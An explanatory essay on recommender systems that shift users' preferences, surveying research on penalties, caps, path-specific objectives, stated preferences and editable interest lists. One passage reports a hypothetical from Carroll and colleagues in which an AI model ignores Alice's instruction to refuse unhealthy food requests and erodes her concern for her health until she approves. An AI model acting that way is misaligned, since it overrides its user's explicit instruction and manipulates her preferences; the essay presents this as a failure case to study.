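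Suppose Ana could acquire her grown taste only after seeing at least one language lesson, and would never find one by herself. In the second session, a lesson would be worth 1 point to her and a history film 5, so she would lose 4 points by seeing the lesson. From the third session on, each lesson would be worth 7 points, 2 more than a film, so she would be ahead by the fifth session. A system that serves natural preferences would never show her the first lesson, however many sessions she had left, because without the recommender she would have kept her starting taste, by which a lesson is always worth 1 point.

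One reply is that this caution is intentional. Acquiring a taste for languages and acquiring a taste for outrage look the same if we consider only the scores, because both give up some value now for more later. Someone has to judge which changes are improvements in order to allow one and forbid the other, and safe shifts were meant to keep the platform from making that judgment. Ashton and Franklin respond that the user can make it. They argue that causal analysis can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that a system has to learn which preferences people want to have.

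### Whether a life without recommenders can still be defined

Unlike with Ana, it is hard to say what a real person would do without the recommender. If her video service disappeared, she would probably go to another service with its own recommender. If every recommender disappeared for her alone, her friends would still send her things that recommenders had shown them, and video makers would still make videos to suit recommenders. If recommenders disappeared for everyone, so much else would change that her preferences in that world might be little help in deciding what to show her tonight.

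One reply is that the definition doesn't need a world without any recommenders. Carroll and colleagues (2022) want to isolate the effect of one recommender on its users, which only requires replacing that system and leaving the rest of the world as it is. But this makes natural preferences depend on what other platforms are doing, as they did when Ana's baseline was a competitor. A company could pass the test while the whole industry changed people in ways none of them would have chosen.

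Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice, but still think it is useful for analysing what an objective rewards. They say designers should be more cautious about how a system could influence people when the baseline is especially hard to define.

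## Training a recommender to limit the preference changes it causes

No platform has a table like Ana's, which lists what she will want after any sequence of items, for a real user. To limit its influence, a platform has to predict how a user's preferences would develop under a policy it has never used and under the baseline. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose learning to predict both from an ordinary interaction log, before the new policy reaches anyone. The platform can then train the policy on simulated users and penalise it for changing their preferences.

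### Learning from a log how preferences change

A log contains slates and choices but no preferences, so a platform can't train a model by comparing predicted preferences with true ones. Carroll and colleagues' model therefore predicts preferences as a step towards predicting a choice:

1. A neural network takes a user's slates and choices up to time t and outputs a belief about uₜ₊₁, which is a probability for each set of preferences she might have next.
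2. An assumed choice model, the one introduced earlier, combines this belief with the next slate to give each item a probability: P(xₜ₊₁ | history, sₜ₊₁) = Σᵤ P(xₜ₊₁ | u, sₜ₊₁) · P(uₜ₊₁ = u | history).
3. Training adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the items that users actually chose.

Suppose that, given Ana's history, the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to her shifted taste and 0.4 to her starting taste. The next slate offers history films and outrage clips in equal shares. With β = 1, she would pick an outrage clip about 99.8 percent of the time under the shifted taste and 12 percent under the starting taste, so the model predicts that she will pick one with probability 0.65. If she does, training raises the probability that the network assigns to the shifted taste after similar histories.

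To forecast the effect of a new policy, the platform runs the model forward:

1. Compute the belief about the user's next preferences from her real history.
2. Draw a slate from the new policy.
3. Draw a choice from the model's predicted probabilities.
4. Add the simulated slate and choice to her history, and repeat until the horizon.
5. Run the whole simulation many times and average the beliefs at each step.

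The penalty also requires estimating what the user's preferences would have been under the baseline. Carroll and colleagues train two more networks for this. One estimates her initial preferences from her later choices, and the other uses that estimate to predict her later preferences. Since no log contains a user's alternative history, they train the forward network to reconstruct the history she actually had. It receives her estimated initial preferences but not the rest of her initial internal state, such as what she expected the feed to contain. In their tests, it was generally somewhat less accurate than the other networks.

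The forecasts can fail if the new policy leads to histories unlike any in the log. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will be varied enough, since platforms usually collect them under many different policies. The forecasts also depend on the choice model. With somewhat wrong values of β, the model still estimated preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change. Larger errors in β worsened both the estimates and the model's predictions of choices it had not been trained on. A platform could therefore use such predictions to compare choice models without observing preferences, though even perfect predictions of choices may leave the preferences behind them uncertain.

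### The penalised objective

Carroll and colleagues start with expected engagement and subtract the two distances defined earlier, from initial preferences and from natural preferences. If they subtract a third of each distance, what remains is a third of

E_π[ Σₜ ( r(xₜ, uₜ) + r(xₜ, u₁) + r(xₜ, uₜⁿᵃᵗ) ) ],

where uₜⁿᵃᵗ stands for the preferences the user would have had by time t with random slates. Penalising the distances is therefore the same as scoring each chosen item three times, by her current, initial and natural preferences, and adding the scores. The designer can give the last two terms other weights. Carroll and colleagues gave all three equal weight, and describe the sum as a way of hedging their bets about what a change in preferences is worth.

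With no recommender as the baseline, Ana's scores are:

| Items shown | By current tastes | By initial taste | By natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, B, B | 19 | 9 | 9 | 37 |
| A, A, C | 17 | 11 | 17 | 45 |
| A, A, A | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |

The system no longer chooses B, B, B, but it now scores a language lesson and a third history film equally. The lesson gains 2 points by her current taste and 2 by her natural taste, but loses 4 by her initial taste. With slightly more weight on initial preferences, the system would not recommend the lesson.

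The weights also determine whether the penalty works. If both added terms had a weight below 0.2, B, B, B would score highest again. The designer can't learn from the log which weights to use.

### What the penalty achieved in simulation

Carroll and colleagues simulated users so that they would know the users' true preferences. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and users value an item more the closer it is to their preference. Users begin near 130 degrees. The consistency of their choices, β, peaks at 1 around 80 degrees and at 4 around 270 degrees. Consistent users engage more, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving users towards 270 degrees. With random slates, users mostly drift towards 80 degrees. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they acknowledge that not every real setting has this property.

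The log contained 10,000 user histories of ten steps each, 7,500 of them for training. In half of the histories, the policy showed the baseline's random mix 80 percent of the time. The model therefore had many examples close to the baseline it later had to predict. A real platform's log might lack such examples.

The researchers then trained recommenders with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. They first trained them with oracle access, that is, directly on the simulated users and with full knowledge of how their preferences change. They also trained recommenders on the model learned from the log, as a platform would have to do. The table gives each recommender's true scores with the original simulated users. The sums are as published and differ slightly from the column totals.

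| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Oracle, myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Oracle, long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Oracle, long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Learned model, long horizon, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
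| Learned model, long horizon, penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

With oracle access, the penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 percent and raised the summed score from 6.33 to 16.05. With training on the learned model, it reduced engagement by 14 percent and raised the sum from 3.36 to 15.52.

The summed score includes the two added penalty terms, so the penalised recommenders were judged by the objective they were trained to maximise. The increase shows that the training worked, and that those two terms could improve greatly with a moderate loss of engagement. It shows that users were better off only if one already accepts initial and natural preferences as part of the standard. Carroll and colleagues also plotted users' preferences, which stayed closer to the initial and natural ones under the penalty.

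A platform would not know the true scores, so it would have to estimate them with the learned model. For the unpenalised recommender trained on that model, the estimated sum was 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. The estimated value of that recommender's items by natural preferences was 1.48, but the true value was −1.83. For the penalised recommender, the estimated sum was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The model therefore greatly overestimated the score of the recommender that a platform would most want to detect. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, so it may be safer to use them to compare policies than to approve any policy that scores above a fixed threshold.

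### Removing the reward for changing preferences

The penalty applies to any departure from the chosen preferences, whether or not the system gains from causing it. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues instead remove the system's gain from causing such departures. The designer marks part of the user's state as off limits, and the system optimises only the effects of its actions that don't pass through that part.

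Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They marked readers' interests as off limits, but not loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to win readers' loyalty with a good service. In simplified form, the causal diagram is:

```
article shown ---> click now ---> loyalty ---> later visits ---> later clicks
      |                                                               ^
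      |                                                               |
      +------X------> later interests --------------------------------+
```

The reward is clicks. The objective leaves out the arrow marked X and any indirect effect on later interests, such as one through loyalty. The system predicts later clicks from the interests readers would have had after the default action, so it can increase its reward by making readers return but not by making their interests more predictable.

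The arrow is missing only from the system's calculation, so an article can still change real readers' interests as a side effect.

The designer can set the default by simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule about how interests usually change, or holding the reader's present interests fixed. Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled choice, although it requires a good simulation of the reader. In each case, the default must not depend on the action being scored, or the recommender will again have an incentive to change the reader's interests.

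A toy problem shows how the method treats changes that have already happened. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If influencing the person's position is marked as off limits, the agent calculates as if the person would stay on the path, so pushing earns nothing and it takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. For the same reason, a recommender trained this way would keep showing Ana outrage clips once her taste had shifted toward them.

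In the news simulation, readers' interests changed more slowly with all three defaults than under ordinary population-based training, and a trusted policy of random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy and loyalty stayed about the same, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, slowed the change at first but eventually increased it, because it made the predictions more accurate and accurate systems show readers the same topics more often.

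The simulated readers' interests still changed under every method, and even completely random recommendations changed them somewhat, because these readers become more interested in whatever they see.

Farquhar and colleagues also knew the exact interests and causal diagram of their simulated readers. A platform would have to draw its own diagram, decide which parts of a person the recommender should not be trained to influence, and estimate those parts from behaviour, perhaps with a model like Carroll and colleagues'.

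### Caps on preference change

A penalty can fail if changing someone's preferences raises engagement enough. Suppose clips were worth 80 instead of 8 to Ana once her taste had shifted. The penalised sum for B, B, B would then be 181, compared with 45 for the alternatives. To prevent this, the designer would have to give each added term more than 12 times the weight of engagement.

A constraint sets a limit that the system may not exceed, however much it would gain. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes maximising a person's estimated well-being subject to several such limits. One group caps how far her preferences may diverge, in total and at each step, from those she would have under a baseline policy. A cap of zero on Ana's total distance from her natural preferences would rule out B, B, B, whatever the value of the clips. A per-step cap would also limit sudden changes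 that later reverse.

Another limit caps the total conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values. For example, a system might satisfy someone's wish to earn more money in a way that undermines her reason for wanting it, such as supporting her family.

Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a starting point, not a complete formal theory. A cap requires the same forecasts as a penalty, and someone still has to choose the limit. A limit that is too loose prevents little, and one that is too tight may leave the system unable to recommend anything useful.

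### Reducing harm when tastes change

A platform may have a narrower aim than limiting every change in preferences. It may only want to avoid leading people towards content it considers harmful. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, study a recommender that never shows harmful items itself. The user either clicks on a recommendation or chooses for herself from everything available, including harmful items elsewhere. The recommender maximises

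P(click) − λ · P(harm),

where λ sets how much harm counts.

Chee and colleagues prove that if preferences are fixed, the penalty doesn't change the best policy, which for every λ is to show the items the user likes most. When she clicks a recommendation, she doesn't go looking elsewhere, so the items that get the most clicks also lead to the least harm.

This changes if recommendations affect taste. In an invented example, a platform can repeatedly recommend one of two harmless films, X or Y. At first the user prefers X, so showing X produces more clicks and less harm. But X resembles some harmful content, and after watching many films like X, she comes to like that content too. In the long run she clicks on X 60 percent of the time and chooses something harmful 13 percent of the time. If the platform shows her films like Y instead, the long-run figures are 56 percent and 3 percent. Y is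 the better choice whenever λ is above about 0.4.

In Chee and colleagues' model, each item a user consumes pulls her taste towards it, while her inherent taste pulls her back. In most of their experiments, her taste after a harmless item is 15 percent her inherent taste, 50 percent the item and 35 percent her previous taste. A harmful item pulls half as strongly. They score each policy by the clicks and harm it produces once her taste has settled.

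Chee and colleagues prove that an obvious method for finding the best policy can do arbitrarily badly. The method chooses the best recommendations for the user's present taste, works out where her taste would settle, and repeats. Because it treats her taste as fixed each time it chooses, it always picks her favourite items and ignores λ. Their own method calculates how a small change in the policy would alter the settled taste, and adjusts both together.

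They tested it with tastes and films derived from the MovieLens ratings data, and counted a film as harmful if IMDb rated it "severe" in any category of its parental guide. For action films, their method led to clicks 81.0 percent of the time and harm 5.5 percent, compared with 77.8 and 7.1 percent for recommending the user's favourite by her inherent taste. Their largest reported improvement on the combined objective, for science fiction, was 77 percent over random recommendations and 37 percent over the favourite-film policy. For fantasy films, the method did no better than the repeated procedure on harm and got slightly fewer clicks.

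The films came from real data, but the rule for how tastes change was assumed. The result therefore shows how to plan recommendations if people's tastes move toward what they watch in the assumed way. Under a different rule, the best films to recommend might be different.

This approach also lets the system change users' preferences. Chee and colleagues attribute their results to the system picking films that are unlike the harmful ones and that users become more likely to click on. The system therefore does better by changing users' tastes, and in many cases would have an influence incentive as defined earlier. Whether this counts as protecting users or manipulating them depends on who decides what is harmful.

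*Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) uses the same kind of planning for a different aim, deriving policies that make as many people as possible favour an option chosen in advance. The best policy sometimes shows people the rival option, because those who dislike it then move towards the chosen one.

### Whether anyone has tried this on real users

None of these papers reports a trial with real users, although the paper by Chee and colleagues had three authors who worked at Meta. Trials published in 2025 or 2026 that test a preference-change penalty are also hard to find, as are reports of a platform using such a penalty. Platforms may have run these tests privately. Dean and colleagues found in 2024 that research on mathematical models of recommenders and their users mostly focused on anticipating and controlling effects, which left room for work on monitoring those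 effects in practice.

A platform could use a live trial to test the part of Carroll and colleagues' method that concerns behaviour. It could forecast what a group of users would choose after a month under a new policy, give that policy to a random half of them, and compare the forecast with what that half actually chose. Even a live trial wouldn't reveal users' true preferences.

Testing whether a penalty had protected users' tastes would be harder. Luo and colleagues point out that a temporary intervention also changes what a recommender learns about its users, so their feeds can stay different after it ends. Two groups might then choose differently because they were seeing different items, even if their tastes had not diverged. Showing both groups the same random slates at the end of the trial would remove the difference in what they see.

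## Serving the preferences people state or endorse on reflection

Most of the definitions so far infer what a person wants from what she does. A platform can also ask her, but her answer will depend on the question. She may want a light comedy tonight, be glad next week that she watched a documentary instead, and wish she chose documentaries without prompting. Discussions of what users "really" want often treat these three preferences as the same thing.

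### Three questions to ask a user

Users can state current preferences that their behaviour can't reveal. They can ask for something the recommender has never offered them, or for less of something they can't resist. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) says that on many platforms, the preferences users express through controls and settings are the most accurate evidence of what they value in the long term.

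But suppose Ana answers honestly and accurately before every session. Her answers then match uₜ, so a system that maximises her stated satisfaction over three sessions maximises real-time reward and shows her B, B, B. Asking her prevents the platform from misreading her behaviour, but the platform can still change the preferences she reports.

Users can draw on experience when they say afterwards what they were glad to have done. Nobody knows how good a film is before seeing it, and some worthwhile things are tedious at first. Ana gets only 1 from a language lesson in the first two sessions, but by the end of the course she may be glad she sat through them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends outside surveys of regret as a check on platforms that claim to serve long-term preferences.

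A user can also say how she would like her preferences to change, which helps most directly with judging a recommender's influence on them. Judging a recommender by Ana's natural preferences gave it no credit for introducing her to languages if she would never have found them alone. If she says she wants to become interested in languages but doesn't want to become keen on outrage, we can distinguish two changes that look alike in the scores.

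### Approval after the fact

To formalise approval after the fact, we can score every session by the preferences the person ends up with. The best policy then maximises

E_π[ Σₜ r(xₜ, u_end) ],

where u_end is her preferences after the last session. Carroll and colleagues call this final reward in their 2024 paper. For Ana, it gives these scores:

| Items shown | Taste afterwards | Score by that taste | Score by current tastes |
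|---|---|---|---|
| B, B, B | Shifted | 24 | 19 |
| C, C, C | Grown | 21 | 9 |
| A, A, C | Grown | 17 | 17 |
| A, A, A | Grown | 15 | 15 |

The clips win again, by a larger margin over A, A, C than under the real-time objective. Real-time reward counted the first clip at 3, its value to Ana when she watched it. Final reward counts it at 8 because it uses her later preferences, and by then she no longer prefers history films. Bob also fares worse under final reward. His first exposure to conspiracy theories is worth −100 to him at the time and 100 afterwards, so final reward favours converting him even if the system has only one step.

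In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant learned in training that soothing her worries leaves her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it ignores her instruction and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and sincerely endorses what the assistant did, although it might have horrified her at the start.

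A survey can't detect this if its only question is whether people are glad of what they got. After three sessions of clips, Ana scores the clips at 24 and would score three language lessons at 3. After three lessons, she scores the lessons at 21 and would score three sessions of clips at 9. In both cases, she says she is glad.

The platform could instead ask her before the first session. But if it asks her to value the items, it is again serving her initial preferences. Under those preferences, B, B, B scores 9 and C, C, C scores 3, so following them protects her from the clips but also rules out the lessons.

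For Ana, it works better to wait before asking for her verdict. Suppose she first spends one session away from the recommender, watching a history film. If she was shown B, B, B, her taste is back where it started by then, and she scores the clips at 9. If she was shown C, C, C, she still has the taste she developed, and she scores the lessons at 21. The best sequence by her delayed verdict is C, C, C.

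A delay helps only if the unwanted change fades before the platform asks and the person spends that time away from whatever caused it. Training a system on delayed verdicts would also reward it more for lasting changes than for brief ones. Following the delayed verdict means that Ana takes two lessons she barely values at the time. Some people would accept that for the sake of a new interest, and others would not.

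### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin define a meta-preference as a preference about another preference. For example, someone can enjoy a guilty-pleasure film but wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself.

They distinguish this from a wish about one's future preferences, which they call a conative preference. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on a whole cuisine. A guilty pleasure doesn't imply such a wish, because a person may disapprove of a taste without wanting to lose it. People also care how their preferences change. A reader might be happy to develop an interest by exploring a subject, but object if a company set out to give her the same interest.

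On this view, a recommender can fail a user by changing her preferences against her wishes or by keeping her from a change she wants. The second failure includes lock-in, which is acceptable or even counts as success under other definitions.

Ana's wish to avoid a taste for outrage rules out every sequence with a clip in it, but the platform must still choose among the rest. Of these, A, A, C scores highest by her current tastes, with 17, and C, C, C scores highest by her final taste, with 21. Her meta-preferences determine which changes to her tastes the platform may cause, but not how much present enjoyment it should give up to bring them about.

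Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users for consent. If a platform knew how a recommendation would change someone, it could tell her before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it had inferred from a person's viewing that she loves 1970s musicals, she could say whether that was right, and the platform could treat a wrong inference as an anomaly.

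This kind of consent requires the same forecasts as a penalty on preference change, and nobody has shown that such forecasts are reliable for real users. A single outrage clip may also have almost no effect on a person, so she could truthfully accept each clip and still object to the combined effect of a hundred. A platform would have to ask about the whole sequence of recommendations, which is harder to describe and predict.

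Meta-preferences can change too, though Ashton and Franklin argue that they are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant nearby may change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, but a chronic illness might change the wish itself. Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could alter someone's meta-preferences and so gain her approval for everything that followed, and they leave open how easy that would be. Alice's assistant does something close to this, since it wears down the concern for her health that would have made her object.

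### How far stated preferences differ from engagement

These distinctions matter less if people mostly engage with what they say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each participant, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said of each whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

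Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking to those from the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers are spread). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list by 0.18. The tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking also expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

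Time spent and stated preferences conflicted for political tweets but agreed for tweets as a whole. The differences were modest and don't support the claim that engagement-based ranking mostly shows people things they don't want. The recommender also influenced the chronological list, because people tend to follow accounts that have appeared in their feeds.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile, they greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without making the feed more one-sided.

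About half the tweets in that small pool came from Twitter's engagement-based ranking, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Still, the result suggests that a feed can follow people's stated wishes closely while giving them less contact with views they oppose.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to sources that the news-rating service NewsGuard rates as high-quality, but did not engage with those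 sources more.

This result follows partly from how the participants were selected. Kim and colleagues counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news and then gave that category at most one coin, and they excluded the four people who showed no gap. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how common the gap is.

In the interviews, participants chose one of three fictional users and built a news feed for that person from 15 posts. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly assembled feeds did. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top. Their feeds had about as wide a political mix as the engagement ranking, unlike the feeds built from stated preferences on Twitter. But people may choose more balanced news for someone else than for themselves.

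Two participants wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but knew too little about the news sources, so they ended up with something close to the engagement ranking. Two others imitated that ranking on purpose, and one of them reasoned that a company would want people to stay on the site. If a platform relies on users to pick out reliable news, their stated preference for it doesn't help much when they can't recognise it.

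### Extending a few answers to every user

No one can answer a question about every item in a feed. Platforms therefore survey some users about some items and predict the remaining answers:

1. Ask a sample of users a question such as how interested they are in a post.
2. Train a model to predict the answers from information about the user and the post.
3. Use the model to predict what every other user would say about every candidate post.
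4. Add the predicted answer, multiplied by a weight, to the other predictions that determine a post's rank.

According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already rank content partly by users' stated preferences, and that doing so can improve retention. Engagement still dominates their rankings, partly because survey answers are much scarcer than clicks.

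The weight given to stated preferences can decide which post ranks higher. Suppose a user has a 0.3 probability of clicking on post X and a 0.2 probability of saying she wants to see it. For post Y, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. If clicks have a weight of 1, Y ranks higher only when the survey prediction has a weight above 0.25. Platforms usually set such weights by trying different values on randomly chosen groups of users. If they keep whichever value gives the best retention, stated preferences influence the ranking only to the extent that this keeps people coming back.

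The prediction also depends on who answers the survey. If people who regret their long sessions close it without replying, the model is trained on answers from those who don't. Two users with the same history also get the same prediction, even if one wishes hers were different. Predicted survey answers can correct for a general tendency to click on things people don't want, but they are a weak guide to what someone who wants to change would prefer.

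### Steering an engagement-based system

Users can also try to get what they want from a system that ignores their stated preferences, by choosing what to open. Shirali calculates how much foresight this takes. Suppose a user gets a reward of 4 from a tempting item and 5 from a better one, and other people's behaviour has made the tempting item the default. If she skips it once, the system can tell what type of user she is and shows her the better item from then on. She gives up 4 now and gains 1 at every later step. If she discounts the future by γ per step, skipping pays when

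γ · 5/(1 − γ) > 4/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali converts this into an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here must be longer than 5 steps. The general threshold is the better item's reward divided by the difference between the two rewards. If the tempting item were worth 4.9 instead of 4, she would have to look more than 50 steps ahead. A user who looks less far ahead keeps opening the tempting item, and the system keeps showing it.

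Now suppose she can signal that she wants something else by clicking a button, which takes 0.2 in effort. She no longer has to refuse the tempting item completely to identify herself. If she spends an average of 20 minutes on the tempting item and 5 on the better one, she can open the tempting item almost a quarter of the time and keep that share of its reward. The horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 4.2. If she spent only 6 minutes on the tempting item, she could open it more often, and the horizon would fall to about 1.9.

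The button therefore helps least with the content that holds people longest, even though they need it most there. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the user knows how rewarding each item is, that her interests don't change during the session, and that the system already knows how each type of user behaves. A real user who is unsure whether the button works has less reason to press it.

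### Turning a written request into a ranking

A text box lets people ask for things that no button covers, such as respectful posts that disagree with them. A large language model could judge how well each item fits a request, but running one on millions of items for every request would be too slow and expensive. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, train a cheaper model to imitate the language model's judgements:

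1. One language model invents requests that film viewers might make, including one-off wishes, standing rules and requests that express a hope for personal growth.
2. Another language model scores how well randomly chosen films fit each request. This produces 220,000 examples.
3. Training adjusts two models, one that turns a user and her request into a list of numbers, and one that does the same for a film. Combining the two lists with the multiply-and-add rule from matrix factorisation should reproduce the language model's score.
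4. The system computes the numbers for every film in advance.
5. When a user types a request, the system computes one new list and multiplies it with all the stored ones.

The final score adds the match with the request to the usual prediction of engagement:

score = engagement score + w · match(user, item, request).

The weight w sets how much the request counts. Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking the films separately by engagement and by the request, then combining the two ranks. In their user study, they set w to 0.995. If the two weights add up to 1, moving up one place in the request ranking helps a film as much as moving up 199 places in the engagement ranking.

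The first test of the system used simulated users. The goal was to make the recommendations for one person in a database of film ratings resemble those for another. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap. Written requests, which a language model revised up to three times, closed 30 to 45 percent of the rest.

They then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for films with filters alone and eight minutes with filters and written requests, in varying order. The ratings are averages on a seven-point scale.

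| Measure | Filters only | With written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Share of films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Share of films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |

All the differences were statistically significant except those in effort and in films marked "interested". With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of engagement. Letterboxd users are also keener on films than most people. The study shows that people felt more in control and liked the lists they got, which reflects what they wanted at that moment. It ended before anyone could watch the films they had found, so it didn't measure whether they were glad of them later.

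One participant began with a detailed request and then decided to make it vague, saying, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". A system that follows requests literally would have given her a worse result than one that left room for surprise.

### Interests that users can read and edit

Meta has applied a related idea on a much larger scale. According to Social Media Today, Instagram began testing a feature called Your Algorithm for its short videos in October 2025, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and later to the main feed. Users can see and change a list of topics that the system has inferred they like. Meta has since announced a version for Facebook, where people can also explain in their own words why they did or didn't like a post.

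Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe the system behind the Instagram feature:

1. A language model reads a summary of a user's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words.
2. The system looks for events in her history that support each proposal, and drops any proposal with fewer than three.
3. It shows her a selection of the remaining interests, which she can add to, promote or remove.
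4. It stores her changes separately, so later inferences can't overwrite them.
5. It searches for items that match the interests she has added, raises them in the ranking and reserves a few of the top places for them.
6. It keeps count of how often each interest has come up recently, so that one request doesn't flood the feed.

When 393 users reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, they rated about 88.5 percent as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 percent reflected things they had viewed without being interested, and 29 percent reflected passing interests. This is direct evidence that viewing history can be a misleading guide to what a person likes. But users may not welcome an interest even when it is accurate. After a month of outrage clips, Ana might agree that she likes them and still wish she didn't.

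The system does respond to edits. On the day users declared new interests, they received at least one matching video for an average of 79.6 percent of those interests. This figure counts only users who went on to view more than ten videos, and some of the matches would have appeared anyway. When Guo and colleagues switched off all the parts of the system that act on edits in a randomised test, same-day delivery of matching videos fell by 33.5 percentage points.

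Removing an interest is harder, because the ordinary recommender keeps showing similar items. A second randomised test added a penalty for items that resembled a removed interest. Compared with the existing filter alone, this made removed interests reappear 11.8 percent less often on the same day and 24 percent less often after 28 days. These are relative reductions, so they don't measure how often people still saw what they had asked not to see.

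Users had mixed reactions to videos that matched interests they had declared. They liked 11.55 percent of these videos, compared with 9.90 percent of their other recommendations. When they used the controls for seeing more or less of something, the ratio of positive to negative responses was more than twice as high for the matching videos. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often, and spent 10 percent less time on each.

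The requested videos did worse on time spent but better on likes. People may be asking for things they value but find less gripping. Poor matching may also have contributed, since a separate model judged about one in eight matched videos to be off topic. Guo and colleagues compared different videos shown to the same group of people, without randomising, so they can't separate these explanations.

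Because the system keeps an edit until the user changes it, an edit can also work as a modest commitment. If Ana removes outrage clips from her list before she acquires a taste for them, the removal still applies when she later wants them. Unlike Alice's assistant, the system is built to keep following Ana's earlier instruction. But she can undo the removal in a few seconds, so it protects her more from drifting into watching the clips than from deciding that she wants them.

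Figures for how many people edit their lists are hard to find. Social Media Today predicts that hardly anyone will, because users prefer convenience, but gives no usage data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that only a fraction of users typically adopt controls of any kind. People who never open the list still get a feed based on the interests the system infers from their behaviour.

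## Whether one definition can serve a person whose preferences change

Ana could develop three different tastes. Each definition so far scores her sessions by one of these tastes or a mixture of them, and the choice of taste largely determines what she sees. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight such definitions in a single mathematical framework. They concluded that each one either risks influencing the person in ways they may not truly want or is so cautious that it often permits only inaction.

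### A decision process whose rewards can change

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations, the actions open to the system, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each step. The reward function never changes, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

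Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in, and call the resulting model a dynamic reward Markov decision process. A cognitive state covers anything about the person that affects her evaluations, including beliefs, moods and preferences. An action can now change both the situation and the cognitive state, and the same step can have different values under different reward functions. For example, an outrage clip in Ana's first session is worth 3 by her starting taste and 8 by her shifted taste.

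A designer could replace the extra machinery with one reward function that treats the cognitive state as part of the situation, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the designer would still have to choose which state's evaluation counts when a step begins under one cognitive state and ends under another. The obvious choice is the state at the beginning of the step, which is equivalent to using the real-time objective.

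They also prove that an ordinary decision process can reproduce any rule for scoring a person's whole history. The system stores everything that has happened as part of the current situation and receives the entire score at the end. A system can therefore still optimise when preferences change, but choosing the scoring rule is difficult.

### Normative ambiguity

A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every set of preferences u the person could come to have. Formally, no policy π maximises E_π[ Σₜ r(xₜ, u) ] for every reachable u. Scoring whole sequences by each of Ana's tastes shows that her case is ambiguous.

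| Items shown | By starting taste | By shifted taste | By grown taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| A, A, C | 11 | 5 | 17 |
| B, B, B | 9 | 24 | 9 |
| C, C, C | 3 | 3 | 21 |

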